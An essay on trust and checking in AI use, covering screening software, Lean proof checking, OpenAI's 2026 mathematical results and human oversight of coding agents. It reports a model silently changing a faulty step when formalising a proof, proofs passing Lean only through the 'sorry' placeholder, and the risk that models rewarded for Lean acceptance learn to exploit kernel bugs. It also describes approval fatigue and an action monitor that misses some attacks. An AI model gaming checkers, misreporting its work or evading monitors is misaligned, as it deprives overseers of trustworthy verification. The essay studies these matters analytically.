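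If trust is defined in the full sense, Hatherley is right that MASAI gives no reason to trust Transpara, because a trial can show that a program finds cancers but not that it has undertaken to find them. His claim about patients and doctors is weaker. He accepts that using a stethoscope or thermometer does not undermine trust, because the patient trusts the doctor who interprets it. A doctor can also defer to a reliable program because she has promised her patient the best care available, and deferring to a better source of information can be part of what the patient trusts her to do. If she ignored the program out of pride and missed a cancer, the patient would have good reason to feel let down by her.

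Hatherley's account also fits screening less well than it fits general practice. A woman who attends a screening usually never meets the radiologists who read her images, so when a program replaces one of them, she loses the care of a stranger rather than that of a doctor she has known for 15 years. The two screening studies counted cancers, recalls and readings, so they do not show whether women trusted their doctors less. Researchers could find out by surveying women about their trust at sites with and without AI and comparing how many return for their next screening.

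The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests a more serious form of Hatherley's worry. Hatherley imagines doctors who openly defer to a program because it is better, but the radiologists in the experiment gave ratings in their own names that often repeated a machine's mistake. A patient of such a radiologist would believe that an expert had judged her images, when the expert had mostly agreed with the machine. She would trust the radiologist as much as before, but would not get the independent judgement she trusted the radiologist to provide.

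### The people behind the program

Hatherley sets aside trust in groups and institutions to focus on trust between individuals. In screening, that leaves out most of the people a woman depends on. She relies on a radiologist to look properly, and on the screening site to choose good software and train its staff. The site relies on the manufacturer to report faults and test its updates, and both work under rules that a regulator has to enforce. Unlike the program, these people can all make commitments and answer for breaking them.

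Some philosophers think that talk of trusting a machine is really about trusting these people. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, by Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025), separates trust between people from trustworthiness, which extends that trust to technical artefacts, and from reliability, a device's ability to do what its designers made it for. Following the philosopher Philip Nickel, they note that trust as a rational bet can apply to a device, but that it is much less clear how trust in someone's motives could. They argue that people extend trust to technology by analogy. When we say we trust a program, we are trusting the process that produced it and the people who organised that process, including designers, producers and regulators. Federica Russo, one of the group, had argued in 2022, together with Eric Schliesser and Jean Wagemans,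 for moving attention from a program's output to the process behind it.

This describes many patients well. A woman who has never heard of Transpara can still believe that whoever runs the screening programme must make sure its equipment works. On Hawley's account, she trusts them if she believes they have this commitment and relies on them to meet it. Hatherley reports that Nickel and Krist Vaesen also tie trust to what the other party ought to do.

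However, it does not describe every user. A radiologist who has compared a program's marks with thousands of biopsy results may rely on it because of that record, even if she thinks its manufacturer is greedy and its regulator slow. If she learned that the company had hidden bad results from its own tests, she would still have the evidence of those thousands of cases, but she would be right to worry about the next update, for which she had no results. People's honesty matters most where there are no measurements, as with new versions, unfamiliar patients, and faults that only the manufacturer can see.

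The source of the measurements matters for the same reason. Charities and the Swedish government paid for MASAI. In the German study, the company that made the program monitored its predictions while radiologists used it, and employed some of the paper's authors. The company's role does not make the results wrong, but it gives a reader who doubts the company more reason to check the analysis, and the researchers published their code so that others could do so. Both programs carry the CE mark, which a medical device needs before it goes on sale in the European Union. The mark means the device has met legal requirements for safety and performance, but it does not guarantee that the device will improve a particular hospital's results.

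Caltagirone and colleagues suspect that talk of trustworthy AI is partly meant to get people to use it, and they want new regulation to focus on reliability. They also concede that spreading trust over a network does not settle who is legally responsible. Suppose a program tags a woman's images as normal, a radiologist glances at them for 16 seconds and agrees, and a year later she finds a lump that was visible on those images. The radiologist can point to the tag, the site to the CE mark, and the manufacturer to its instruction that the radiologist makes the final decision. The woman can feel let down without working out which of them is right, because the screening programme invited her and undertook to have her images read with care. Even careful readers miss cancers, so she may have no complaint about the miss, but she can expect the programme to find out whether anyone read her images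 carefully.

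## Computer proofs and checking in place of trust

A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years whether she was right, but a reader can check the steps of a mathematical proof as soon as it is written. If someone has checked every step, it should no longer matter whether the author was honest, careful or even human. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about how far checking can replace trust since 1976, when a famous proof first depended on a computer.

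### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested this in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and other mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, argued by contradiction. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needed a fifth colour. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. For each arrangement, a computer checked that a four-colouring of a certain smaller map would always extend to the larger one, sometimes after a few colours changed places. Every smaller map needs only four colours, so the supposed exception would need only four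 as well. The computer work took about 1,200 hours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no person could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on evidence that the machine and its program had worked properly. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he thought that mathematicians who accepted it had admitted the kind of evidence physicists use, and so had changed what they meant by a proof.

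Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon publishes brilliant proofs that his colleagues can follow, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to read. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and is more reasonable than an appeal to Simon only because people have better evidence about how computers work.

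Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs contain calculations too, and that anyone who accepts a long calculation relies on evidence that the person who did it was competent and paying attention. The history of the four-color theorem supports them. Readers could survey Kempe's proof, yet they missed its mistake for eleven years. People had to check much of Appel and Haken's argument about their list of configurations by hand, and later readers found errors there that the two had to correct.

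### Depending on colleagues

John Hardwig's work on expertise is another reply, although he was writing about knowledge in general. His *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, who had measured how long certain particles last. None of them had the skills or the time to do the whole experiment, so each accepted colleagues' results without being able to check them. If knowing something required a person to hold all the evidence herself, nobody would know how long the particles last. Hardwig later made a similar point about mathematics, using Louis de Branges's 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which drew on people from several specialities.

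Hardwig thought that a scientist in this position has to believe that her colleagues are honest as well as competent, which makes her attitude trust in the full sense. His argument removes one objection to the four-colour proof, since people can know a result that depends on work they cannot check. But it does not make relying on the computer trust in the same sense, because readers expected Appel and Haken to report the computer's results truthfully and expected the computer only to work.

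### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, now the best known, works in roughly four steps:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's language, which leaves no room for ambiguity.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often as brief commands such as "simplify this expression".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete chain of elementary inferences.
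4. A small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows by a fixed rule from the definitions, the axioms or results it has already accepted. If one does not, it rejects the proof.

Suppose the author wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so she has to supply a *k* for the sum of 2*a* and 2*b*. She offers *a* + *b*, and the kernel confirms that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which follows from an earlier result about multiplication. If she had offered *a* + *b* + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof. Its check is the same whether she understood the problem, guessed, or tried a thousand answers.

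The kernel is small so that people can audit it, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a person verifying a formal proof needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement of the problem. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in a similar system, Coq. Readers could then rely on a general checker that other people had used on many other proofs, instead of programs that Appel and Haken had written only for this theorem.

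This refutes the third step of the argument that using a machine learner is an act of trust. According to that step, acting on a program's output means depending on the program to have understood the task. A mathematician who uses a theorem because the kernel accepted its proof does not depend on the author's understanding, though she does depend on a few other things.

### What a reader still has to rely on

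When a computer checks a proof, the most important thing left to trust is that the formal statement means what people think it means. Lean's library, for example, sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, which is convenient because every division then has an answer. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 1/*x* = 0 has a solution, *x* = 0. Someone who read that statement in the ordinary way would think Lean had proved a falsehood.

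*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no further program can close this gap completely. To compare a formal statement with the question mathematicians had in mind, a program would need a formal version of that question, and a person would eventually have to judge whether the symbols in that version mean what the mathematicians intended.

In a 1979 attack on formal methods for checking computer programs, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued more broadly that mathematicians believe theorems because colleagues read, discuss and reuse them, and that nobody would do this with long mechanical proofs. Proof assistants have made this view hard to defend for the steps of a proof, but people still need to read the statement being proved.

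A reader also has to find out what a proof assumes. Lean has a placeholder, the word "sorry", that makes it treat a result as proved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit of 44 proofs by one model. Lean had processed all 44 without error, but the audit rejected 19 for relying on this placeholder. Authors can also add their own axioms. Rute (2025) warned in a discussion among Lean users that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Neither the placeholder nor an added axiom is hard to detect, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem.

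A fault in the kernel is more serious. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* The disproof exploited a bug that let an author get Lean's kernel to accept any statement. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both. Programmers have since fixed both bugs.

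Two independent checkers protect well against accidental errors because they are unlikely to fail on the same proof by chance. They protect less well against an author who searches for bugs in them. Developers could unintentionally train a language model to do this by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof. The program that attacked KataGo found its ring strategy in a similar way, by being rewarded for wins.

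*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes that formal checking only moves trust from the author to other software. Readers do still have to trust the kernel, its compiler and the processor. But the paper is wrong to claim that they must also trust the model's chain of reasoning, since a sound kernel rejects a bad inference however the model arrived at it. It is also considerably better to rely on a small, public program with a long record than on a new and opaque one. A faulty processor could still produce a wrong verdict. Running the check on several machines makes this very unlikely, though Tymoczko could fairly say that the reason for thinking so comes from engineering, not mathematics.

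### OpenAI's releases in 2026

For decades, formal proofs took too long to be much use in research. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week's work. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the job was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI systems have changed this. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs.

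On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model reached this result in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the Lean version of the proof.

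The largest release followed on 6 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model tried roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

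OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had ruined the main argument of one and a construction that the other two used. The company revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

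Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof. He said acceptance would take time. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

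A mathematician who wants to use a result with a Lean proof can start by reading the statement and its definitions. Without a Lean proof, she has to decide whether to spend weeks on a manuscript that a sign error could invalidate. She is then a little like Simon's colleagues, except that she has the steps and could read them if she had time. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have saved readers a lot of work, because a sign error in a central argument would normally stop Lean from accepting a formal version that followed the text.

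OpenAI's announcement of 26 October is a stronger example of checking without understanding. The company said that a model had solved the first half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists examined the claim and accepted it on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the Lean version of the proof corresponded to the problem. They published this version, about a million lines of code, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

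The physicists' decision was reasonable, given how Lean works. They applied their expertise to the part that needs human judgement and let the kernel check the inferences. Other people can inspect the code, but few can tell whether its definitions capture what physicists mean by the theory. Most will trust the five physicists to have looked carefully and reported honestly, much as Hardwig's physicists trusted each other.

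### Formal proofs that differ from the written ones

Mathematicians who want to learn from the Navier–Stokes result will mostly read the paper, not the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the two differ. They begin with the simple claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof they gave to GPT-6 Astra was wrong, because it factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the corrected version, but the original proof was still wrong.

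They found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not checked the paper, not that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

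Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could always translate mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result concerns the worst cases, so their examples are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice. Those translations go wrong because nothing requires a model that keeps revising until Lean accepts its proof to preserve a faulty step, or even a sound one that is awkward to formalise.

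Formal checking also doesn't settle questions of credit. Scientific American reported that experts had complained that two of the August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denied having seen their work before they released it, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished work. Researchers who do so count on the company to treat their ideas honestly, which a proof checker cannot verify.

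### Why mathematics suits checking

Checking can substitute for trust here partly because it takes much less effort than finding the answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take many attempts, but checking that 83 and 97 are correct takes a single multiplication. Similarly, an author may have to search through a vast number of ideas to find a proof, but the kernel only has to check the steps of the finished one.

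The other reason is that mathematicians have an exact standard of correctness. Once they have fixed the statement and the axioms, a proof is correct if every inference follows the rules. Lawyers have no such standard for deciding whether a concession in a brief was needless, and doctors disagree about whether it is good to find a cancer that may never spread. A Go program can instantly check that a move is legal, but nobody has a quick way to prove that it is the best. In much ordinary work, checking an answer properly can take almost as long as producing it.

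Even in mathematics, the advantage of checking over trust shrinks when the statement is difficult to formalise. Anyone who knows what a map is can understand the four-colour theorem. But to state in Lean that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, someone first has to define what it would mean for such a theory to exist, and only specialists can judge that definition.

### Proofs that nobody understands

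A proof could establish the right statement and pass every checker without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that establishing a result and understanding it are separate achievements, and raises the concern that funders of mathematics will stop paying for understanding once machines can establish results. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give far less insight than expected into the surrounding field.

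Many people who use a theorem would lose nothing by not reading its proof. An engineer who needs to know that four colours are enough can rely on Gonthier's proof without reading it. She also takes less risk than a doctor using the pneumonia network, because the theorem has no hidden group of exceptions. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the official Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the new proof was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work, since their predictions had already been extremely accurate.

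Mathematicians want more from a proof than a certificate that the theorem is true, because they use proofs to find other theorems. When Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof, for example, he understood the method well enough to see that it still proved a weaker theorem, that five colours are always enough. Almost a century later, Appel and Haken used Kempe's way of swapping colours in their own proof. Although Kempe's proof was wrong, mathematicians understood it, which made it more useful to them than a bare certificate would have been.

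A certificate can still help people understand a theorem, because they can work out why it is true without risking the effort on a false claim. They may also find an easier proof once they know the theorem is true, although nobody has found a short proof of the four-colour theorem in fifty years, and some theorems may not have one.

Mathematicians already have a practical reason to understand OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. It applies an outside force to the fluid, which the official problem allows, but they would also like to know whether a fluid can break down without one. The kernel's check of the forced case doesn't help them answer that, so they will have to work out why the vortex forms and whether it needs the force.

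## Software agents and how much people check their work

Software agents can read files, run commands and send messages. Most of this work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel to check it, so the person who delegates it has to decide how much to check herself. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed sets of code changes to review in the morning.

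The engineer could have checked the work at several points. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers respond when agents ask for permission, lists four kinds of oversight that earlier interviews with developers had identified: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. All four take time, and a developer who reads every command may save little over doing the job herself. If she reads nothing, she depends entirely on the agent. Some philosophers think that how much she trusts the agent is largely a matter of how much she checks its work.

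### Trust as a property of reliance

Baier and most later philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else. Mariarosaria Taddeo suggested a different structure in her 2009 and 2010 work on "e-trust", or trust in digital environments. As Ferrario explains, her model concerned artificial agents that rationally choose which other agents to deal with. A program that takes data from another program relies on it, with a lot of checking or very little. For Taddeo, trust is a property of that relation, much as speed is a property of a journey, and it reduces the effort the program needs to reach its goal.

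In 2023, Michele Loi, Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò extended this idea to all reliance, including reliance between people, and put it in mathematical form. They assume that, other things being equal, trust falls as monitoring rises. They also assume that trust rises with the "stakes", by which they mean the gain a person expects from relying on the other party, minus possible losses. The stakes depend on how confident she is that the other party will succeed. A made-up formula, much simpler than theirs, shows how these assumptions work:

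degree of trust = expected gain / (1 + monitoring)

Suppose a developer expects to gain 60 by delegating a job and spends 2 units of effort on checks. Her degree of trust is 20. It rises to 30 if she cuts the checks to 1 unit, or if she checks as much as before but greater confidence in the agent raises her expected gain to 90.

The formula assumes that trust rises in proportion to the stakes. If the developer gives the agent a job worth ten times as much, with the same confidence and the same checks, her trust comes out ten times higher, even though her opinion of the agent hasn't changed. A defender could say that she is relying on the agent for more, which is one thing people mean by trusting someone a lot. But because the measure combines her opinion of the agent with what she has to gain, it is hard to use as evidence of either.

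Ferrario's own account starts from what people want when they rely on AI. He thinks their reliance should be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. His example is Bob, a lung specialist at a busy hospital who uses a program to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the program when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. He does this well, but he takes much longer than colleagues who do it equally well. He says you can never be too sure, so he compares the program's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him a special interface.

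Bob's reliance is appropriate but inefficient, and Ferrario treats this inefficiency as a low level of trust. Bob could come to trust the program more by checking less. He could also become more confident in it but keep checking as much as before, for instance because hospital rules require it. His reliance is calibrated if he relies on the program because of its actual abilities. The special interface takes time to use, which lowers his trust at first, but what he learns from it may justify fewer checks later.

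### The objection that all reliance becomes trust

Ferrario accepts that on his account, "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust". A sailor would therefore trust the tide to some degree, and Kant's neighbours would have trusted him to take his walk. This conflicts with Baier's distinction between relying and trusting.

Benk and colleagues, who include Ferrario, allow more room for Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. They read the 2023 theory as allowing "reliance without trust", where the degree of trust is zero or close to it. This would cover Baier's customers, who relied on the other shoppers but had little confidence in them. But Kant's neighbours were highly confident that he would appear and didn't bother to check, so the theory still counts them as having a high degree of trust in him.

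Ferrario considers the complaint that his account oversimplifies trust by leaving out feelings and moral expectations. He replies that critics take these from relationships between people and still have to show that they belong in dealings with machines. His account also gives researchers something they can measure. This is a fair reply about machines, but the 2023 theory also covers people, and for them the omission is important. One employer might stop checking her accountant's work because she believes he is honest, and another because her accountant would go to prison if he stole. Both may be equally confident and check equally little, but the first has an expectation of her accountant that the second lacks.

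Baier also wrote, in a 2013 essay that Ferrario quotes, that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". But for her, checking less results from counting on the other person's good will and is not what turns reliance into trust.

### When a check is worth its cost

A developer can decide how much to check without settling what trust is. Let *p* be the share of the agent's tasks that contain an error, *c* the share of errors that a check catches, and *L* the cost of an error that gets through. Then

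average saving from a check = p × c × L

A developer should check an agent's work if the check saves more on average than it costs. Suppose a check costs 5, an error costs 500 and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If 2 per cent of tasks contain an error, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 on average, so she should check. If the error rate is 0.5 per cent, a check saves only 2, so she should skip it. The two options cost the same at an error rate of 1.25 per cent.

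If the agent improves and the developer then stops checking its work, Taddeo, Loi and Ferrario would all say that she trusts it more. But a factory manager could use the same formula, which includes nothing about obligations, to decide whether to keep inspecting bolts.

The formula can also justify stopping for reasons unrelated to the agent. If an error costs 100 instead of 500, a check at the 2 per cent error rate saves 1.6, so she should skip it even though the agent is no better than before. She should also stop if her checks rarely catch errors. An observer who saw only that she had stopped checking couldn't tell which of these was the reason.

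A developer can calculate that checking an agent's work isn't worthwhile and still trust the agent. Similarly, a manager who fully trusts her assistant may also work out that his expense claims are too small to be worth reviewing. But the calculation can justify only calibrated reliance, so if it is the developer's only reason for leaving the agent alone, her decision isn't an act of trust in the full sense.

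### What people stop learning when they stop checking

The developer needs an error rate for this calculation, and she learns it mainly by checking. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1.25 per cent, she would need about 300 checks in a row that found nothing, which would cost 1,500 at 5 each. Even if the true rate were 0.5 per cent, she would have only about a 30 per cent chance of catching no errors in 300 checks. If she stops after a few dozen good results, she is partly guessing at the error rate.

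The agent's error rate can also change after she stops checking, because the company releases a new version or she starts giving the agent harder work. If the rate rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent, her average loss per task rises from 2.50 to 15. She may not find out until an error does enough damage for someone to notice.

She could keep checking one task in 20, chosen at random, at an average cost of 0.25 per task. Over 1,000 tasks, she would have about a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one error if the rate had risen to 3 per cent, and an 18 per cent chance if it were still 0.5 per cent, so one caught error would be a reason to look more closely. A spot check can be worth making for what it reveals about the error rate, even when the error it might catch would not justify the cost. On Ferrario's account, the effort of checking reduces her trust, but without some checking her reliance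 may not stay calibrated.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that involves no such calculations. To trust something in this sense is to stop asking whether it will do its job. A climber trusts her rope if, halfway up a cliff, she doesn't wonder whether it will hold. People have too little time and attention to question everything they depend on, so they treat some things as settled and build them into what they do, almost as they do with their own hands or memory. Nguyen thinks this is why people can feel betrayed by an object that fails them. He presents this as one kind of trust, which can exist alongside the kinds that require good will or commitment.

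A developer who spot-checks her agent's work and recalculates its error rate every month doesn't trust it in Nguyen's sense, however little she checks, because she still treats its reliability as an open question. Another developer who approves every request without reading it may trust her agent completely. Bob could also trust the program completely while carrying out every check his hospital requires.

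Nguyen's account shows why trust can be both useful and dangerous. A climber who trusts her rope can concentrate on her next move, but someone who has stopped asking whether an agent is reliable may not start again when the agent changes. But this isn't trust in the full sense, because it adds to reliance a habit of not questioning the rope or the agent, not a further expectation of it.

### How often people let an agent act without approval

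Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until August 2026, the agent normally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn these requests off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

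Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that these users had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. If so, they were monitoring the agent differently, and it is hard to say whether they monitored it less overall. But some interruptions had little to do with oversight. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent.

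The comparison doesn't prove that experience made people less inclined to approve each step. Anthropic notes that some may have taken a while to change the default setting; people who dislike approving every step may also be more likely to keep using the program. The agent itself sometimes stopped work to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions could partly replace checking, as when a colleague admits he is stuck, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

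Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take an action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before it starts. The high approval rate need not mean that people are careless, because most of the actions are harmless.

The same article describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it called a coding study, then replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Most of the testers had probably stopped reading the requests. Fifty harmless requests give some reason to expect that the next will be harmless too, but a dangerous command still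 looks dangerous to someone who reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The developer in the earlier example caught 80 per cent of errors. If she caught only 13.6 per cent, a check at the 2 per cent error rate would save 1.36 instead of 8, and a check that cost 5 would not be worthwhile until the error rate passed 7 per cent. A quick click costs much less than 5, so it may still be worthwhile, but it does harm if she or her employer takes it to mean that someone has reviewed the command.

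The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a change in its product. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used a second program to review the agent's actions on most individual and team plans. This program blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In a separate test, it missed 7 per cent of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12 per cent before improvements.

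An automatic check of this kind takes almost no effort from the user, so it can be worthwhile even when errors are rare. But it looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the project. It does not establish that the code does what the user wanted, and she has to rely on the checking program as well as the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

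Developers who check an agent's code may not check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Code review can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any sign in the code.

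In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents said they approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and grow tired of approvals, but the researchers did not design the survey to test such explanations. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and what they reported may differ from what they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* mentions an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how code reviewers said they would treat AI-written code and how they actually read it.

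### What people hand over and what they regret

Outside programming, much of the evidence is about what people say they would delegate. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI about nine of 45 tasks each. In 15 per cent of answers, people wanted an AI agent to do the entire task, and in 16 per cent they wanted it to do none. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average answer was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

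People who trusted the agent more with a task wanted it to do more. After the researchers accounted for other factors, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale went with about 0.47 points more in how much of the task people would hand over, and concern about privacy made no clear difference. The link with trust fits Ferrario's account, but people rated trust and delegation one after the other for imaginary uses of AI, so it doesn't show that trust leads them to delegate. How much collaboration they thought a task needed was unrelated to how much of it they would hand over. Someone can apparently want an agent to do most of a task and still want to be closely involved.

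Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But only 8.8 per cent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. The other participants may have taken this for granted, or may not think about it until an agent acts without asking.

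An experiment with real tasks suggests that such an experience can matter. *Assistant or Actor?* reports on 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer, for five tasks. In one task, they had it write and send an email to a professor, and in another it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

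| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 commented that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first. The paper calls their reaction "delegation regret", meaning they were unhappy that the agent had acted without their approval, even when they had no complaint about the work. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

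The researchers had expected a mistake in the assignment check to be more serious than one in the email, but it produced no such reaction. The students could look at the agent's answer before submitting anything, but they couldn't take back the email. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in other ways, so they can't say which difference mattered. The email also received the lowest score for success, which may explain part of the fall in trust. Because the study included only 20 students, all at one university, the exact ratings are less informative than the comments.

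The calculation about checks treats them as a way to catch errors, but those comments suggest that a person may also want to read an email because it will go out in her name and she wants to decide what it says. She might ask to read emails drafted by a human assistant she trusts completely, too. A wish to approve things is therefore weak evidence of distrust, and under Ferrario's account, her wish to have the final say could wrongly count as a lack of trust.

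The students' wishes varied a good deal from task to task. Wu and colleagues, however, found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities. The findings are compatible, since all of the developers' activities were part of making software and most of the students' tasks had no effect on anyone else. The developers said they would give agents more freedom if the agents were reliable, but in more than half of their answers they also asked for limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo what it has done.

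An undo button can make it sensible to check an agent less without making the agent more reliable. If the developer in the example can reverse most mistakes, so that an error loses her 50 instead of 500, a check at the 2 per cent error rate saves only 0.8 on average, and she can leave the agent alone.

### Matching oversight to the task

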